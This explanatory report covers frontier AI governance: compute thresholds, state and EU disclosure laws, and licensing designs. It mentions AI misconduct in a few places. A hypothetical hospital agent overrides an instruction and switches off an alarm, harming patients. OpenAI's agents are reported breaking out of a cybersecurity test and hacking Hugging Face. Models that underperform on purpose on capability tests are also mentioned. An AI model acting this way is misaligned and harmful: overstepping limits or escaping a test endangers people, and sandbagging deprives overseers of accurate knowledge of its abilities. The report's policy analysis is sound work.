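# Disclosure, licensing, audits, provenance certification and incident reporting for frontier AI, and which international bodies could host them

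## What are the five tools, and which developers would they cover?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, able to write, program and reason across many subjects. Few companies can afford the computing needed to build one. Governments began writing rules for those companies in 2023 and 2024, and the rules now include the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Much of this law responds to the fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks without human direction, or escape its developer's control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version before final enrolment), treats such a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1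 billion in property damage.

Proposals for overseeing frontier developers draw on five tools, most of them already used in finance, medicine or aviation. Disclosure means giving the public or an authority information about a model or a developer's practices. A licence is official permission that a developer needs to train, deploy or sell a model. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. Provenance certification confirms the origin and history of a piece of content, a dataset, a model or an AI agent's action. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused harm or breached a safety limit specified in the rules.

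| Tool | Who acts | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Before or at release, then at intervals | A fine for silence or falsehood; the model usually stays on sale |
| Licence | A public authority | Before training, release or sale | The developer may not go ahead |
| Audit | An independent examiner | At intervals, often yearly | The examiner records the shortfall; others decide what follows |
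| Provenance certification | A certifier, or whoever signs the record | When the item is made or changes hands | The item's origin stays unproven, whether or not it is safe |
| Incident report | The developer, sometimes a witness | Hours or days after the event | A fine for a late or missing report; the lesson is lost |

The five tools overlap in practice. For example, the engrossed Illinois text bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This resembles licensing, but it remains disclosure as long as the agency cannot reject a complete statement. All five tools also use evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

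### One developer, from training run to accident

Suppose a company called Calder plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. A few days before training begins, Calder has reserved its chips and fixed its design, so it knows fairly well how much computation it will use. Disclosure starts at this point, with a notice to an authority. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, recommends sending the notice required by the EU's AI Act at this stage. Estimates made months earlier are very uncertain, and a notice sent after training starts leaves less time to prevent harm.

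Under a licensing regime, developers would need the government's permission instead of only having to notify it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a path in which companies first notify the government, later submit a "safety case" (a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe), and eventually need a regulator's approval before training and again before release. Neither the EU act nor the state acts require such approval.

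While the model trains, Calder keeps provenance records of the datasets and earlier models that went into it. When training ends, Calder signs a digital fingerprint of the model, so that anyone with a copy can check whether it matches the original. Calder then tests the model, publishes a summary of the results and releases it. Months later, an auditor compares the unredacted test logs with the summary and finds that the team skipped a promised test of how the model behaves as an autonomous agent.

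Later, a hospital group puts the model in charge of equipment schedules. The agent overrides an instruction and switches off an alarm system, and patients are hurt. The provenance record lets investigators establish which version of which model was running. Calder files an incident report, for which the Illinois text would allow it 72 hours. A regulator can then make the skipped test a condition of the next licence, auditors can add it to their criteria, and developers can cover it in their next disclosures. The tools also depend on one another. An auditor has little to check if the developer has published no claims, and a report about a model of unknown origin may send investigators to the wrong company.

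### Counting computation

Whether Calder owes any of this depends mainly on how much computation it uses to train a model. Legislators cannot know a model's capabilities before it exists, so they use training computation as a stand-in. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all. The EU's act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings the heavier duties. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains, and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety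 law* estimates that the Californian law covers roughly five to eight companies.

A short formula gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from how training works. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. For Calder's model:

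6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost ten times the EU's threshold and just under the three states' threshold. The approximation held up well when Erben and colleagues tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, giving 3.8 × 10^25 operations against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They also give a hardware-based check, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations a second each and 40 percent utilisation, would finish Calder's run in four weeks.

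Calder's model is so close to the state threshold that small choices in how compute is counted can change which rules apply. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. If Calder's design used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. Including post-training raises the total, and the engrossed Illinois text adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry observers' estimates that such work takes 10 to 20 percent of the whole training budget. If 9.6 × 10^25 covers only the first stage and post-training makes up a tenth of the total, Calder's model comes to about 1.07 × 10^26, which is above the state threshold. The Illinois text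 would then require a report of the hospital accident if it meets the act's definition, whereas below the threshold the text only encourages one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions, such as whether to count the computation that generates synthetic training data, or a failed stretch of training that engineers restart from a saved copy. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding repeated work and discarded branches would let developers leave large parts of their effort uncounted. Outsiders don't routinely check the total, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all rely on figures the developers report themselves. Even an honest cross-check is imprecise. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which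 is enough to put a model like Calder's on either side of the state threshold.

### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C / g^t after t years. With threefold annual improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A model below California's threshold could then do what only models at the threshold can do today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same threefold rate to estimate that a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

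Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a different method and estimates sixfold. It combines many benchmark results into one capability score and measures, within three families of Meta's Llama models, how much the score rises with extra computation when the training recipe stays the same. It then attributes to better algorithms the part of the yearly rise at the frontier that computation does not explain. The results differ so much between the three families that the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. At sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years and would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

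A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For tiny models, a decade of progress may amount to a factor of only 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000. Most of the measured gain at large scale came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture that language models now use. A regulator who plans for a smooth decline in the computing power needed could therefore see little change for years and then a sudden drop.

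The safety report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, including many no longer at the frontier. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026.

The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch the newest and least understood models has to rise with the frontier, so after two years of fivefold annual growth, 10^26 would become 2.5 × 10^27. One meant to catch every model with some dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same two years if they improve threefold annually. The first figure is 225 times the second. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models and have a standing expert body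 adjust it, lowering it only as a last resort because a lower threshold would also cover old systems. This approach works only if another rule covers dangerous models trained with less compute. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, a power that Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* also describes. In California, the state's technology department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

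Training thresholds also miss computation spent after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by "thinking" longer about each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds still work as a first screen but do not govern what happens once the model exists.

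### Other ways to draw the line

The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is one based on money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Cost is easier to understand than FLOP, but a cost threshold also becomes outdated, because the price of a given amount of computing falls by roughly a quarter each year. Accountants would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues estimate that reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million. Revenue, the states' second test, exempts universities and start-ups, but it also exempts well-funded companies with almost no sales, at least from the heavier duties.

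Measured capability comes closest to what regulators care about, so in principle it would be the best trigger. But test results come only after training, a developer can train or prompt a model to underperform, and a poor score may mean that the testers did not know how to elicit the ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property subjects a company to regulation, the company has a reason not to look. Capability tests therefore work better as a supplement to a compute threshold, to cover models it misses, than as the only trigger.

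Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than sort models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The case for this is strong where the danger lies outside any single model, such as a stolen algorithmic secret, a saboteur on the staff, or a system the company runs internally and never sells. Spending also changes more slowly than training methods, and a few firms account for most of it. But a spending test could miss newcomers with small budgets. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and a similar firm could reach a worrying capability while spending well under $1 billion a year. Combining a spending test with a power to designate individual models would cover more than either would alone.

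According to Crowell & Moring, a recent US executive order creates a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which ones count. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Such discretion stays useful longer than any numerical threshold, but developers cannot plan around it.

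### What national rules cannot reach

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. This gives states much more control over products than over training. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU could check a declared training run against cloud providers' records only by enforcing its law abroad or with another government's help. A company that trains a model overseas and uses it only there may never be subject to European or American rules.

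Copies of a model can also spread beyond the reach of the laws that bind its developer. The EU's extra duties apply to open models with systemic risk, but they bind the provider, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards in a country with no such law. A thief can do the same with a stolen model. Belfield observed in 2024 that no AI company met the security level that would probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone a capable state. A domestic licence doesn't control a stolen copy abroad, and an incident report filed in one country helps other countries only if someone shares it with them.

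These gaps are the basic case for an international host, a body with the members, staff, rules and meetings that states need to run a tool together. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes and reward states for joining with access to advanced chips. Less ambitious hosts could circulate incident reports or help states accept one another's audits. Any host that relied on a compute threshold would also have to agree on the number and keep it current. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification. Only four specify thresholds, and the level at which they would prohibit training outright ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

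## What should developers disclose, and to whom?

Most of the law that now binds frontier developers is disclosure law. Anyone drafting such a law must decide who receives the information, whether it concerns one model or the whole company, when it is due, and who chooses its contents.

Each choice involves a trade-off. If Calder, the imaginary developer from the last section, publishes its test results, researchers, customers and competitors can look for mistakes, but Calder will leave out whatever would help a rival or a hacker. A confidential report can include more, but only a few officials will read it. A document about one model can give test scores, while one about the company can explain who has the power to stop a release and how the company guards models it never sells. Disclosure before release gives outsiders time to object, while disclosure afterwards can draw on how people have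 used the model. A prescribed template makes it easy to compare companies and spot gaps, but it can soon be out of date because testing methods change quickly.

### California's SB 53, duty by duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), they must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including which capability levels the developer treats as dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally.

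SB 53 lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, Calder could satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them. Calder must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

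The transparency report covers one model and is due at or before its release. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the document developers usually publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information. Because the report can appear on the same day as the model, outsiders may have no time to object before release.

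A model that Calder uses only inside the company needs no transparency report, because the act counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it. For internal use, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish redacted versions of such reports, which would take little extra work because they already have to write them.

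The act also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity tester at Calder would qualify, but a data-centre engineer with the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior, but not to the press. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence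 that it would have acted the same way anyway.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of people the law protects. According to the Assembly's analysis, those amendments removed contractors from that group, made the internal-use summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

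That $1 million is the maximum for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier company that skips its transparency report faces no fine under the act. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion.

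### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take a similar approach, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as a sign of consensus on published safety frameworks.

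The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure to an authority. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, to give information about the model to companies that build on it, and to publish a summary of the training data. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet the act's further duties. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, before release, a report on the model. They publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

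| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Safety framework; report at release | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; transparency reports | Training-data summary; other summaries where needed |
| For an authority | Internal-use risk summary, usually quarterly | Internal-use risk report, quarterly | Disclosure statement (engrossed text) | Technical documentation on request; framework; model report before release |
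| Who chooses the contents | Developer, within ten topics | Developer, much as in California | Developer, much as in California | Developer, within more detailed requirements |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff; anonymous channel | Lawyers' summaries disagree | Covered employees; anonymous channel | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No general yearly audit |

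Two law firms disagree about whether New York's act protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no whistleblower provisions in it, while Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protection among the duties all three states impose. Davis Wright Tremaine also presents Illinois's internal reporting channel as an advance on California's, but California's text already contains the anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors.

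The EU's powers of inspection and punishment go further than California's. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents and, if those prove insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

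### What the first year showed

Safety frameworks are the easiest of the new disclosures for outsiders to study. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and compared each commitment across successive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

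Eight of the revisions came with an account of this kind and contained 392 material changes between them. The accounts missed 118 changes entirely. They touched on another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming a group of commitments without saying what had happened to them. Zhu's strict measure counts both:

share of changes not identified = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

A lenient measure that accepts vague mentions gives 30 percent. One missed detail is the point at which Google DeepMind would treat a model's effect on AI research as dangerous. The old threshold was a substantial acceleration of progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. The new text refers only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI made its commitment to continue outside research and government access discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its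 changelog mentions the change.

Across twelve revisions of developers' frameworks, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict measure, readers could not identify 70 percent of the weakenings from the developer's account, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. This doesn't prove concealment, because 122 of the 252 changes that readers could not identify were new or stronger commitments, which a company would have no reason to hide.

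SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped so far. The unidentified share was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before the act took effect and 67 percent in the five after. That is too few revisions to show that the law made anything worse. Elon Musk's company xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. If xAI is a large developer and the June revision was material under the act, xAI was required to publish a justification.

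The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude language models did much of the coding, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu was the only human who coded independently. The models often disagreed about whether a vague mention should count as an announcement. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the strict rate was 52 and 55 percent instead of 58, so the broad finding doesn't depend on one coder.

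Officials gained less from the first year than outside readers did. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and only gave contact details on its website. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing in August, an official from the office said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general has since begun investigating the hack.

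Californians learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A regulator would most want assessments of both, but no public disclosure under SB 53 has provided them.

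### Does "trust but verify" hold up?

Supporters defend SB 53 with the phrase "trust but verify", which comes from the state's 2025 policy report. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, so that public bodies can check it and write better rules later. This works only if developers know how to manage the risks, report honestly and face a real check, and if the evidence reaches legislators in time.

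Developers have most of the knowledge, because they hold the models and test logs and employ many of the people who understand them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Critics object that a company which writes its own framework chooses the standard by which others will judge it. Defenders usually reply that SB 53 makes the company keep to what it wrote, but the company can also rewrite it. The penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break. Zhu's figures don't yet show such an effect, since 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them before the act and 72 percent did so afterwards.

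Requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, as Zhu proposes, would be a modest amendment that removes much of this weakness. A redline, a copy with all edits marked, would show every change automatically, although readers would still have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic's redline for one revision showed all five material changes, while the accompanying changelog and version history left two unidentified. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, and readers of its account of that revision could not identify 58 of the 86 changes. The EU code already requires a changelog that states how and why a framework changed, and the AI Office receives each update within five business days, so it could compare the versions itself.

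Whether developers report honestly is harder to establish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that they have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later use their written statements against them. The same paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check its claims. The written record deters lying only if contrary evidence is likely to surface, so it matters greatly who counts as a whistleblower. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that under laws on training data, a company may prefer the penalty for silence to the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure would invite. A frontier developer that had found a serious flaw could likewise prefer a $1 million penalty to disclosing it.

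The argument is weakest on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text gives the Office of Emergency Services no routine right to inspect a developer or read its unredacted documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed that such checks are feasible when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026, but they did so voluntarily and could refuse next time. California has started to fill the gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent audits and the other a state registry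 of auditors.

The evidence has reached legislators mostly outside the filings SB 53 requires. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53 after the hack. Nothing filed under the act prompted the request. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due only from January 2027, and will be anonymised and aggregated. Singer and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their assessment isn't wholly detached, because several people who worked on the study have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI. On the evidence of the first year, California has a system that relies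 on trusting developers and has only begun to build the means to verify what they disclose.

### Secrets, attackers and paperwork

Developers worry that disclosure will give away trade secrets. A detailed account of Calder's training data or testing methods could save a competitor months of work. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason, as long as the developer describes and justifies each one as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted text for five years. But the act sets up no procedure for checking whether a redaction was necessary, so a developer could redact an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret, and readers could not tell. Giving the full text to an authority or an auditor, as the EU does with technical documentation, protects trade secrets and still allows someone to check the redactions.

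Security is a more serious concern. A report that explains which prompts defeat a safeguard, or how testers drew out a model's knowledge of pathogens, would help the people the law is meant to stop. The public needs to know that a safeguard failed and what the developer did about it, but not how it was defeated. SB 53 requires summaries and permits redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security. However, a state office that collects confidential risk reports from every large developer becomes an attractive target for spies. The act limits access within the Office of Emergency Services to staff who need the information, but each additional state that requires its own copy adds another place it could be stolen from.

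Companies also complain of having to file much the same information with several governments. For the few large developers, the burden is probably small. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI wrote one governance framework to match all three states' laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal rule in place of California's own incident reporting. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

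A federal law could replace some of the state duties. *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (Mondaq, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would adopt the states' approach nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. That would cut paperwork, but the public would learn less if the federal law were weaker than the state laws it displaced. KPMG (2026) warns that the state laws could also face challenges under an existing executive order, and that it is unclear whether the laws' option to defer to federal rules would protect them.

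## Should the most capable AI models need a licence?

Disclosure laws leave developers free to decide when to train and release a model. Licensing limits that freedom by requiring a public authority's approval first. Governments already license airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the idea's public supporters, citing their answers to the US Senate in 2023. In June 2026 the US government said it was not creating a licensing regime, and ten days later it used export controls to force two models off the market.

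### Five things a government could license

A government can license the company, the training run, the computers, the model's release or its use. That choice determines what an applicant has to prove and what suspending the licence can achieve.

| Licence for | What the applicant must prove | Who decides | What suspension does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Security against theft, competent staff, sound procedures for managing risk | A supervisor, much as with banks | Stops the company's new training runs and releases |
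| A training run | Expected capabilities, security, plans for testing and for stopping | An AI regulator, before the run starts | Halts the run and keeps the unfinished model locked away |
| A computing cluster | That it tracks its chips and knows its customers | An AI regulator or a trade ministry | Cuts off large jobs or new chips |
| A release | Test results, working safeguards, monitoring after release | An AI regulator, using independent tests | Ends access to a hosted model, but can't recall downloaded copies |
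| A use | That the model is safe for that task and setting | The sector's own regulator, or an AI regulator | Stops that use and leaves the model available for others |

A developer licence suits risks that come from how a company works rather than from any one model. If Calder has weak security and a habit of skipping tests, those faults will affect whatever it trains next. But a regulator might hesitate to suspend the licence, because that would stop the company's whole frontier programme. New York's new register is much milder, since it requires large developers to identify themselves but not to pass a safety test. They must register by 1 January 2027 or risk enforcement action, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

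A licence for the training run covers the months before anyone outside the company sees the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives reasons to start that early. Thieves can take a model before its release, companies use new models internally, and some developers may sell only the inventions a model produces. US law already requires similar permits in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors.

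A cluster licence mainly helps to enforce the other licences, because even a secret training run needs thousands of chips. A use licence would have applied to the hospital group that let Calder's model run its equipment, but not to a person at home who asks the same model for help with a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that people who prefer to regulate how models are used want to spare developers "burdensome licensing regimes".

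### Four designs

Anderljung and colleagues start with a licence for wide deployment and treat a development licence as a possible addition. A developer would have to meet safety standards to get and keep a deployment licence. The four standards they suggest would require the developer to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it, let outside experts examine the model, match the conditions of release to the risk, and reassess when new information appears. A development licence could also require protection against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run.

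They did not want licences introduced immediately, because in 2023 they thought the burden might outweigh the danger from the models of the time. They reserved licensing for activities where evidence suggested that large-scale harm was possible and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They also wanted governments to invest first in standards, testing methods and expert staff.

*Certified Safe* describes the procedure in much more detail. Any planned training run above a large compute threshold would enter a certification process, which for Calder would have four steps:

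1. Before training, Calder applies for a Training Authorization. It submits the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how its capabilities will develop, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and Calder write a "certification basis". The regulator lists every requirement for legal deployment, and Calder plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
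3. After training, Calder runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

In the earlier example, an auditor found months after release that Calder had skipped a test of autonomous behaviour. Under licensing, the missing result would have delayed the deployment card, but only if the regulator had put that test on its list.

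The procedure comes mainly from the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, but the historical argument comes from medicine. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

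The analogy supports licensing less firmly than it first appears to. A toxicity test would have exposed the 1937 poison, but the company had no duty to run one. For some AI risks, no equivalent test exists yet. A drug also has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, and its users can connect it to new tools after approval. Some users will also work hard to defeat a model's safeguards, whereas patients in a drug trial don't try to make the drug poisonous. The history is more useful as a guide to how regulators grow. The FDA began with a short review of safety alone and gained stronger powers as evidence accumulated.

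ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, would reach much further than the largest models. It has three tiers:

- A training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant must present plans for limiting risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.
- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
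- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't significantly increase its capabilities.

The second threshold is low. Roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Even at full speed, such a cluster would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP:

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

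ControlAI's proposal would therefore require licences for many computing centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time, although several small clusters could work together. It would also forbid developers to build systems of any size that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Read literally, the last prohibition would stop a company from using one model to help build the next. A regulator could respond to a breach by withdrawing licences, deleting systems or pursuing criminal charges.

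Belfield proposes a slower move from notification to approval, with duties and security rules that tighten as models become more dangerous. Approval of a training run would resemble the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors could send coded challenges to random chips, because a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. In the final phase, a "release gate", the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising deployment. To make companies take part, the government would allow only those that comply to accumulate the chips needed for frontier training.

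Belfield's gradual approach has a practical advantage over ControlAI's because the regulator would learn from each phase before it had to make a harder decision. However, a developer could produce a dangerous model before the later phases began.

### The nearest existing practice

China has the closest thing to a working release licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees the process and publishes lists of the services that have completed it. Technical requirements from 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least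 95 percent of a sample of questions it should decline.

China's filing requirement is not officially a permit, but in practice it amounts to a licence for public release. Providers wait until the filing is complete before opening a chatbot to the public, and the authorities can order a non-compliant service to suspend operation. The requirement does not cover training alone, because the measures exempt models that a company or laboratory does not offer to the public in China. The tests concentrate on political content, discrimination and other unlawful output, so passing them is little evidence of whether a model could help with a biological attack.

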